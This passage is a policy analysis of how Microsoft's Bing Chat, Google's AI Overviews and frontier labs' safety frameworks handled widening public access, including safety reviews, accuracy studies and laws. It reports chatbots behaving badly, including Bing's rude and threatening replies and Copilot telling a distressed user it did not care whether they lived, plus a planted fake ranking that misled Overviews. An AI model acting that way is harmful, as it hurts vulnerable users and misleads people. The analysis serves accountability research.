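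At least one tester complained about rude replies from the chatbot that month, more than two months before the launch, on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum. Futurism reported more than one such complaint after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to them. Microsoft told Futurism that Sydney was "an old code name for a chat feature based on earlier models".

These complaints make Microsoft's explanation of how it missed the fault look incomplete, because people outside the company had already encountered something similar. According to gHacks' *More Chatting, More Learning*, the company said its internal testers hadn't run into the problem because their chats weren't usually "long or intricate". That is plausible, since short conversations wouldn't reveal a fault that appears only in long ones.

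It is unclear whether anyone on the Bing team read the forum posts before February, though they were on Microsoft's own site. An earlier model's rudeness could have had a different cause, which would make the complaints a weaker warning about the new one. Still, staff could have followed up in a few days by running a hundred 30-question conversations with the new model, some of them deliberately hostile. They would probably have seen the problem.

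Semafor criticised Microsoft for not initially disclosing the India tests or what it had learned from them. It acknowledged Microsoft's record as a leader in AI ethics but called such disclosure the bare minimum under the company's own principle of transparency. This criticism seems right to the extent that early users could have tested the chatbot better if they had known what earlier testers found.

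The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft early that year, urging it to slow down. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* describes the concern as adding GPT-4 without further training. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* summarises the same story, so the two accounts count as one piece of evidence. If the report is accurate, the model's supplier had identified the general risk before users found the particular fault. Neither summary describes a test result that OpenAI gave Microsoft, and a general call for more training is much easier to set aside than a transcript of a threat.

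### The safety board dispute

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review such releases. Microsoft later wrote that the companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and had used them to review GPT-4. These processes required a model that crossed agreed capability thresholds to be reviewed before its first release or its deployment in another product.

In a June 2024 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said the process had failed in India. He said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new Bing there in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider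 release.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this in the same article, saying the India tests had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. Microsoft reportedly reversed the denial later, acknowledging that small trials had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed them.

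Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was sceptical of the claim when it first appeared. It noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it, but also that confidentiality agreements may have kept former employees from saying more. The scepticism was fair at the time because Kokotajlo's account was partly second-hand. The reported reversal removes much of the reason for doubt, but it supports the claim about missing approval more than the claim that the board did nothing afterwards, for which Kokotajlo remains the main source.

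Some of the disagreement may be about whether a small trial counts as a deployment. A company could sincerely consider it ordinary product testing to mix a new model's results into a fraction of searches in one country, even though the people receiving those results are members of the public. They can encounter the same faults as anyone after launch, so a review that starts only at the official launch comes too late for them.

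Windows Central relayed a later report that Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India and that Sam Altman had not shared this information with OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the joint safety board. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. The account is second-hand and does not establish how much Altman knew at the time.

Natasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, described a wider problem in testimony played in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. She said directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to the Piedmont Exedra. The reported testimony didn't mention India. Musk's lawyer separately alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness for Musk,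 assuming the allegation was true, said no board should accept such conduct. These accounts make it less safe to assume that OpenAI's directors would have heard about a missed review, though they don't settle what happened in 2022.

### Was it reasonable to keep widening?

The case for widening access was fairly strong once the five-turn cap was in place. Mehdi reported an average of about three chats per session in the first month, so the cap restricted most people little. Bing's erratic behavior was also easy to notice, since a user who gets a declaration of love from a search engine knows something has gone wrong and may well post a screenshot. Invented facts with invented sources, which The Decoder listed among the general problems of such models, are harder to notice and probably did more harm. Pausing the whole preview because of Sydney would have been a response to the more embarrassing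 problem rather than the one that was probably more harmful.

Microsoft's broader defence was that it had to learn from real use. It wrote in its first-week review that the work "can't be done solely in the lab", and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that the lab couldn't have revealed such behaviour. The preview did turn a few obscure complaints into a problem that executives had to deal with in ten days. But this argument supports having a preview more than expanding one. A few hundred thousand people would have produced plenty of long conversations, and expanding to several million mostly adds examples of a fault the company already knows about.

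Even rare failures could have affected many conversations. Mehdi counted more than 45 million chats in the first month. If a chat means one question and its reply, as it did when he announced the caps, that is about 15 million sessions at three chats each. At the earlier rate of 1%, about 150,000 of those sessions would have had 50 or more messages without a cap, and more would have reached 15 questions. Most long sessions presumably went fine, but if even one in a hundred of those 150,000 had gone wrong, there would have been 1,500 bad conversations in a month, some of them with people in distress.

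The main argument for a pause is that Microsoft had not established what caused the problems. It had two guesses, a cap that addressed one of them and, from March, a tagging system that plausibly helped. Users would also have lost fairly little by waiting, since they still had ordinary Bing search and could use ChatGPT if they wanted a chatbot. Most of the loss would have been Microsoft's, because it was trying to win users from Google.

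Microsoft could have kept admitting people under the five-turn cap and made each increase in the cap depend on a measured failure rate at that length. This would have preserved nearly all the benefit of widening access. Extending the preview to phones on 22 February looks defensible by that standard, though Skype groups were a poor place for a chatbot whose known problem was its tone. The increases to 15 and 20 turns are harder to defend on the published evidence.

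A year later, Microsoft's chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, was still producing disturbing replies. Fortune (2024) reported that it told a user who said they had post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist, shared an exchange in which Copilot gave mixed messages about suicide. Microsoft said users had deliberately tried to provoke such replies and that it had strengthened its filters. The product had changed a lot since February 2023, so these replies may not share a cause with the Sydney transcripts. But they weaken the argument that the fault was only embarrassing, because a person in crisis could receive the same replies without trying to provoke them.

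## Google's AI Overviews: from opt-in test to billions of users

An AI Overview is a short answer, written by one of Google's Gemini language models, that appears above the ordinary search results with links to web pages. Google began testing the feature in May 2023 as the Search Generative Experience, an experiment that people had to sign up for. In May 2024 it renamed the feature and switched it on by default in the United States. Unlike the people who had joined Bing's waitlist for a chatbot, Google's users got AI-written answers in their ordinary searches without asking for them.

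Liz Reid, the head of Search, said overviews would reach hundreds of millions of people within a week and more than a billion by the end of the year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*. Like Microsoft with Bing, Google announced the next expansion before it had results from the current one.

Google opened the feature to more people but showed it on fewer searches. 9to5Google (2024) reported that overviews were less common than during the experiment. Search Engine Roundtable carried figures from before the launch: 14% of queries produced an AI answer automatically, 28% produced one only if the user pressed a button, and 58% produced none. Restricting the feature by query is a safeguard that has little downside, because people who don't get an overview still get the links.

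### Glue, rocks and Google's explanation

Within days of the launch, people were sharing an overview that suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza, and another that gave a serious answer to "How many rocks should I eat?"

Google's *AI Overviews*, a post from late May 2024, attributes such errors to the system misreading the query, misreading the language on a web page, or having few good pages to draw on. Almost nobody had written seriously about eating rocks, a gap Google calls a "data void", so the system relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. The glue advice came from a discussion forum. Google also said many of the screenshots were fakes, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

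Google argued that overviews generally don't make things up, because they only show information that top web results support. That may be true, but an overview can still be wrong when the top result is a joke, as in the rocks case, where the model accurately repeated its source.

The only error rate in the post is for violations of Google's content rules, such as potentially harmful or obscene text. Google found them on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a wrong date breaks no content rule. Because it counts unique queries, a bad answer to a popular question presumably counts once, however many people see it. Google said overviews were on par in accuracy with featured snippets, the extracts from web pages that it was already showing in search results, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

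Google kept the product on and made more than a dozen changes. It got better at detecting nonsensical queries so that they wouldn't trigger an overview, limited satire and humour, and used fewer forum posts where they could lead to misleading advice. It also switched overviews off for some queries where they hadn't proved helpful, but didn't say which. It tightened the conditions for showing overviews on health queries, and said it already aimed to show none on hard news. These changes fit the causes Google named, but it didn't publish failure rates from before and after them.

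### What a year of testing missed

Before the launch, Google tested AI Overviews by red-teaming (having testers try to make the system fail), evaluating samples of typical queries, and running trials on a share of search traffic. It said that none of these tests was quite like having millions of people try many new searches.

A sample of typical queries or a trial on live traffic would almost certainly not have included the rocks question, because practically no one had asked it before the screenshots spread. Volunteers in the opt-in test also had less reason to look for absurd failures than users did after the launch, when a funny one could go viral. Google then saw new nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors.

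That explains how Google missed this particular question, but it's a weaker explanation for missing the general fault, which was that the system took jokes literally. Before the public release, testers could have spent a few days turning a few hundred satirical headlines and joke forum replies into questions and reading the answers. Google didn't say whether its red team tried anything like this. The team may have found the fault and judged it too rare to matter, in which case it was a known problem at launch.

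Two years later, people could still exploit data voids. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published an invented ranking of tech journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put himself first. A day later Google repeated the ranking and cited the made-up contest, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article. Ned Adriance, a Google spokesperson, replied that most such examples are searches people wouldn't actually make. Google said much the same in 2024, and it's probably true of this search. But a business can fill a data void in the same way to be named the best in an obscure trade, and its customers may well search for that.

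### From one country to 229

Aral and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran 24,000 queries and collected results for 243 countries. They found AI answers in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 in 2025. In the original seven, exposure to overviews rose by 67% on average. France was among the few countries still without them. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, note that Google began turning overviews on by default in parts of the European Union only in early 2025.

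The audience for AI Overviews grew as Google made them available in more places. TechCrunch's *Google's AI Overviews have 2B monthly users, AI Mode 100M* reports 1.5 billion monthly users in May 2025 and 2 billion in Google's next count, published that July. Fortune (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion by May 2026.

In 2024 Google justified AI Overviews with user feedback, saying that people were more satisfied with their results and asked longer, more complex questions. Later it mostly cited usage. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) credits overviews with "meaningful query growth", especially among younger people. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), described people adopting "one seamless search experience" across overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat version of search. In October 2026 he said that AI investments had helped searches grow at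 their fastest rate in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Most of these statements were for investors, so they predictably emphasised growth. But people may search more because the answers are good, or because they need a second search to check the first. The claim about satisfaction is also in doubt. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% without improving users' reported satisfaction.

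### How often the answers are wrong

The New York Times commissioned the best-known accuracy test from Oumi, an AI start-up. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was answering the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February.

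Over the same period, the links in AI Overviews became less useful for checking answers. The share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. In February, only 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported, according to Oumi. Asked what year Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987 instead of 1986 and linked to three pages. One had no date, one was inexact and the third gave both years.

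Google said the test had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The first objection is probably the weaker one. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3% of their scores on a smaller, fact-checked version that Google made, so correcting the questions might reduce a 9% error rate to 6%. Wrong answers in SimpleQA also wouldn't easily explain the improvement between the two tests, which used the same questions. The second objection is stronger because most people don't mainly search for hard trivia. The error rate may be much lower on easier questions, but it could also be higher on requests for advice, which SimpleQA doesn't cover.

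There are other reasons for caution. Oumi used AI models to judge the answers and checked only a small sample by hand. It graded whether each overview answered the question correctly, but not whether any extra facts in it were true. Google may also give a right answer and a wrong one to the same query seconds apart. The Decoder adds that the test didn't compare overviews with ordinary search results.

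Xu and colleagues partly avoided the problem of unrealistic questions by using real ones. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending American queries into Google and got an overview for 13.7% of them. They split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims, and a language model compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages. It found no support for 11.0% of the claims. The pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims, conflicted with each other on 1.4%, and did not address the other 7.0%.

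The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower. The researchers didn't collect social media and video pages, and the rate would fall to about 5.3% if those pages supported every claim they could have. Weather forecasts also changed before the crawler reached the cited pages, so some supported claims may have been counted as unsupported. But a claim can be false even if its cited page supports it, and the rocks answer would have passed this test. Just over half of the queries were about sports, so even this sample isn't typical of what people ask Google.

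Oumi found that about a third of claims were unsupported, three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found. The two studies used different questions, and Oumi checked claims only against the passages Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues checked them against whole pages. Oumi's test is closer to what a reader does when following a link and reading only the highlighted passage.

### Error rate and error count

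The error rate is the share of answers that are wrong, and the error count is the number of wrong answers people receive. To estimate the count, multiply three numbers:

wrong answers per day = searches per day × share of searches with an overview × error rate

The Star reports that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. If 13.7% of them produce an overview, as in the trending sample, Google shows about 1.9 billion overviews a day. At a 9% error rate, about 170 million of those would be wrong each day, or 7 million an hour. At a 6% error rate, about 113 million would be wrong each day.

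Published totals are higher, mainly because they are based on more overviews. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gives 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 600 million a day, which matches the formula's result if half of all searches produce an overview. The Times article gives tens of millions of errors an hour, while the formula gives 51 million an hour if every search produces an overview. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) notes that such totals are hard to pin down. A large part of the uncertainty is the share of searches with an overview, which in the trending sample was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest.

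It is easier to work out whether the number of wrong overviews rose or fell than to estimate the total. Between Oumi's two tests, the error rate fell from 15% to 9%. At those rates, the number of wrong overviews would stay the same if the number of overviews grew by two thirds (15 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.67). Monthly users grew by about that much between May 2025 and May 2026. The table below pairs the error rates with the user figures, although their dates don't quite match, and starts from an assumed one overview per user per day.

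| Users | Overviews per user per day | Error rate | Wrong answers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1 | 15% | 225 million |
| 2.5 billion | 1 | 9% | 225 million |
| 2.5 billion | 1.2 | 9% | 270 million |

If use per person stayed the same, the larger audience offset the lower error rate, and the total number of wrong answers didn't change. Any increase in use per person would have raised that total, even though the product was much better. Google reported fast growth in searches, which suggests that use did increase, but its reports don't establish how many overviews each person saw.

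Correct answers rose much more, from about 1.3 billion a day in the first row to 2.7 billion in the last. A growing count of errors therefore doesn't by itself show that Google should have stopped widening access. Ordinary search results also mislead people, so the harm from overviews depends on how many extra mistakes they cause and how serious those are. The count doesn't measure seriousness, since a wrong museum date adds as much to it as a wrong drug dose.

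### Health answers, and the ones Google withdrew

The Guardian investigated health overviews in January 2026 and reported that some gave misleading advice. Google then removed overviews for some searches, including "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". A normal range can vary with the patient and the laboratory, so numbers without that context can falsely reassure someone who is ill. Google wouldn't comment on individual removals. Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* reports Google's statement that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information wasn't inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites. Even if that is right, an accurate answer can still omit something the patient needs to know.

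At first, rewording the search could get around the removal. The Guardian found that "lft reference range", which uses an abbreviation for liver function test, could still bring up an overview. Storyboard18 writes that checks several hours after the Guardian's report found no overviews for any of the variations, though Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode.

An earlier study, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), examined searches about baby care and pregnancy and found medical safeguards in only 11% of overviews and 7% of featured snippets. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. This makes Google's 2024 claim that overviews were as accurate as snippets less reassuring, at least for these topics. A later Guardian report by Gregory, *Google puts users at risk by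 downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, criticised how Google displays its warnings that medical answers may be wrong.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of health answers. In September 2026, the researchers put 3,611 questions to Google from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. In 2024, Aral and colleagues found AI answers on only 1% of Covid queries. The two sets of questions are too different to compare directly, but Google has evidently become much more willing to answer health questions since it tightened the rules in May 2024.

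GPT-4.1 graded the overviews and agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other. On a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had also listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one. That is about 460 overviews, or 13% of all those graded, though the other questions had no listed claims to check for.

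Missing content was a bigger problem than false statements. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness, and most of the lost accuracy points were for omissions. The test was somewhat unfair to overviews on completeness, because the criteria were meant for longer chatbot replies. The questions were also long for a search engine, with a median of 31 words. Overviews did well on emergencies, advising care with the right urgency 94.9% of the time.

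Citations were little help in judging an answer. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the linked pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, and well-supported answers were no more accurate than poorly supported ones. Overviews without citations scored about as well as the rest, and they were more common on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). Support was higher in the trending sample, at 94.8% of health claims, but that sample contained only 74 health overviews. If the September result holds up, it undermines Google's main argument from 2024 that the answers are reliable because web results back them.

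Agnoli and colleagues want Google to switch overviews off for health questions that are too complex or risky. The case for this seems fairly strong outside emergencies, since people would still see the ordinary results, whose sources scored slightly better on four of six credibility measures. But switching overviews off would deprive people of many useful answers, and the researchers didn't test whether people make better decisions from links alone.

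Outsiders also have no good way to tell which answers need withdrawing. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that harm from AI health guidance leaves no record outside the platform and that users have no channel for reporting it. People share absurd answers, as they did with Bing, but a patient with a liver disorder who is wrongly told that a test result is normal has no reason to post a screenshot.

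## Company frameworks and laws on when access may widen

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each decided for themselves when GPT-2, Bing Chat and AI Overviews were ready for more people, and none had published what result would stop the expansion. Since 2023 the leading developers have written frameworks meant to set such conditions in advance. These frameworks deal mostly with catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, so they would hardly have applied to Bing Chat's declarations of love or AI Overviews' suggestion to put glue on pizza.

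The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The developer tests whether a new model has reached a threshold and, if it has, must add safeguards before releasing it. The number of users does not affect whether a model has reached a threshold.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk. In cybersecurity, it might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind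 of threat, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. The framework requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, and to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

OpenAI's process begins with automated tests. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research, such as laboratory studies. If the model has crossed one, a Safeguards Report describes how the harm could happen, which safeguards address each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The panel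 can then recommend deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards.

The panel only advises. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, appoints the panel's members and can act without the panel's participation. The board can reverse the decision.

Under this process, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI doesn't give a probability for that phrase. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the 2025 revision, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems right. LinkedIn, by comparison, stated the error rates it would accept when it released a website feature. Nobody can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, but OpenAI does set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard and could publish those thresholds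 before it tests a model.

OpenAI's process applies to new frontier models and to updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability. Widening access to an existing model restarts the process only if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys the model, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply as a result. OpenAI's examples of such changes are letting customers train the model further, releasing its weights and adding significant new features. Adding users or countries isn't among the examples, though OpenAI could decide that it counts.

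As with AI Overviews, the number of failures grows with use even if the failure rate stays the same. If a filter misses one dangerous request in 1,000, a preview that receives 100 such requests a month will let one through about every ten months. A wider release that receives 10,000 will let through about ten a month. The Safeguards Report could still look accurate, because the filter's measured effectiveness hasn't changed.

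OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 7 August 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that eleven days later OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward). That would move an important check from release to training.

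OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It sets a much lower bar for harm than the older document, counting a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. For cyberattacks, the two upper tiers largely repeat the older document's wording for High and Critical, but the top tier doesn't require OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI promises more generally not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level.

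This second framework comes closer to covering wider access. For models under EU law, OpenAI will update its report on a model if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. One of its examples is a change in how people use the model, or in how OpenAI builds it into other systems, that materially increases risk. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. But it won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, so a hundredfold increase in users might not lead to an update at that review.

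### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of ability. Anthropic rewrote this policy in February 2026. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't commit the company to following those recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

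The thresholds in Anthropic's policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in sensitive roles, and automated research. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and its riskier internal ones. The report describes the tests and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a formal role in overseeing the company.

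A Risk Report must go to an outside reviewer in two situations: when the trust requests it, and when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic has removed so much from the report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

The reporting interval is a weakness when access grows quickly. Bing Chat went from its first preview to an open preview in less than three months, so a similar expansion could begin and end between two Risk Reports. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with the last report or to disclose the differences. Under that promise, it would have to disclose a weakened filter, but not necessarily that many more people were now testing the same filter.

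Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. A newer set of lower levels covers significant but less severe risks. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment. It may skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the "appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. This exception is sensible because it lets Google learn from a small preview before it completes the full assessment.

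Google also considers the scope of a deployment when it judges the remaining risk. Small, private deployments may pose substantially less risk than large, public ones, so a justification that depends on small scale should weaken as access widens. But Google's rule for assessing a later version applies only when the model's abilities have materially increased, and an increase in users alone doesn't meet that condition. Monitoring after release may still lead Google to update the assessment, though Google sets no number of users at which it must do so. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the updated framework as an improvement overall but criticises its thin governance section and reliance on internal judgment.

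| Framework | Main evidence | Who decides | Would more users alone trigger a new review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse | Only if the earlier reports no longer apply |
| OpenAI, Governance | Risk assessment and model report | As above | Possibly, if the change in use materially increases risk |
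| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No; the next scheduled report would cover the model |
| Google DeepMind | Capability assessment, plus a structured safety argument at critical levels | A governance function that Google doesn't name | Not automatically; monitoring may prompt an update |

### When a rival releases first

The 2025 Preparedness Framework covers cases where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm such a release, it writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share enough information to validate that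 claim.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still block legitimate users.

The main criticism is that the least careful developer sets the standard. The third condition limits this, since OpenAI couldn't let its safeguards fall below its rival's, but it could lower them from far above the rival's to slightly above. The first condition is also weaker than it looks, because small increases add up. If ten developers release models in turn, and each raises the overall risk by 4% and judges that too little to be meaningful, the risk rises by 48% in total. The same problem arose with GPT-2, when OpenAI compared the full model with the strongest version it had already released.

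Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful condition because it would let outsiders challenge the decision. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models in ordinary judgments about safeguards, so a rival's release could influence those judgments without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements or announcing anything.

Google and Anthropic also take competitors' models into account. Google DeepMind lists the abilities and safeguards of other public models among the factors it assesses, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. It doesn't promise to announce when this affects a decision. Anthropic's board and the trust must explicitly approve a Risk Report if such reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

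Anthropic also promises to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably the most worrying case. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

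### Staged access as a safeguard

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups, gives more direct advice about access in its 2023 guidance on deploying foundation models. The advice depends on a model's abilities and how the developer releases it. For the most capable models, the Partnership recommends starting with staged rollouts and restricted access, and considering open availability only once the developer is confident that it can manage the risks. The guidance is voluntary, and the developer judges when it has enough confidence.

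OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives "iterated deployment to wider user groups" as an example of a possible safeguard, alongside identity checks and monitoring for abuse, but does not require it.

Widening access in stages lets a company find faults while few people are exposed to them, and it gives everyone else time to adapt. Banks might improve their fraud checks, for instance, or schools might change how they set exams. The extra time is useful only if people know what is coming and act on it, so a private preview with no published findings does very little to help a school prepare.

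Some risks, however, appear only at scale. A hundred testers can discover that a chatbot writes persuasive propaganda, but not what happens when thousands of accounts post it during an election. Someone planning fraud also has little reason to attempt it in a closely watched preview if the same model will be open to everyone in two months, so the absence of abuse among selected users is weak evidence of how later users will behave. Staged release can therefore create false assurance, especially if a company relaxes its monitoring after an uneventful preview.

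These are good objections to treating a preview as proof of safety, but they don't show that releasing to everyone at once would be better, since the same people who misuse the product would get access sooner. A company that stages access should expect abuse to start after the widest release, and should probably have its strongest monitoring ready by then.

### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety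 incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These are duties to publish and report. Neither law requires a company to get a regulator's permission before it releases a model or admits more users.

SB 53 has some indirect influence on releases because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If OpenAI deployed a model whose risk exceeded the level it had declared acceptable, the state could seek a penalty. But OpenAI sets that level and can change it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep their conditions vague. OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is in a different document, so California may not be able to enforce that promise in the same way.

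The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The code also gives staged access as an example of a safeguard. A company might admit vetted users first, then expand gradually based on what monitoring finds. This is the closest that any rule with legal weight discussed here comes to describing a properly run waitlist.

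Under the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a company that doesn't comply. The Act doesn't require advance approval for such models, so the Commission would normally use this power after a model is on the market. A company could still widen access quickly, before the Commission intervenes.

### Faults below the thresholds

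A limited preview is most likely to reveal faults such as flattery, false answers and weak protection of minors, and critics could fairly say that the frameworks leave a gap here. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that flatters people into bad decisions could meet the first two criteria, but it would probably fail the last because the harm builds up slowly and the company can retrain the model.

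Harm spread over many people can also be large without meeting the legal definitions. In a product with a billion users, a fault that costs $2,000 each time and affects one user in 10,000 each week would do $200 million of damage a week and reach $1 billion in five weeks. But it wouldn't meet the $1 billion figure in the Frontier Governance Framework, which applies to a single incident. It would take nearly ten years to reach $100 billion, the bottom of the range in the Preparedness Framework.

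Companies can add risks to these frameworks and later remove them. OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework but removed it in 2025, a change Fortune mentioned in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI argued that persuasion needed solutions across society and didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society had to respond but denied that this let OpenAI "off the hook".

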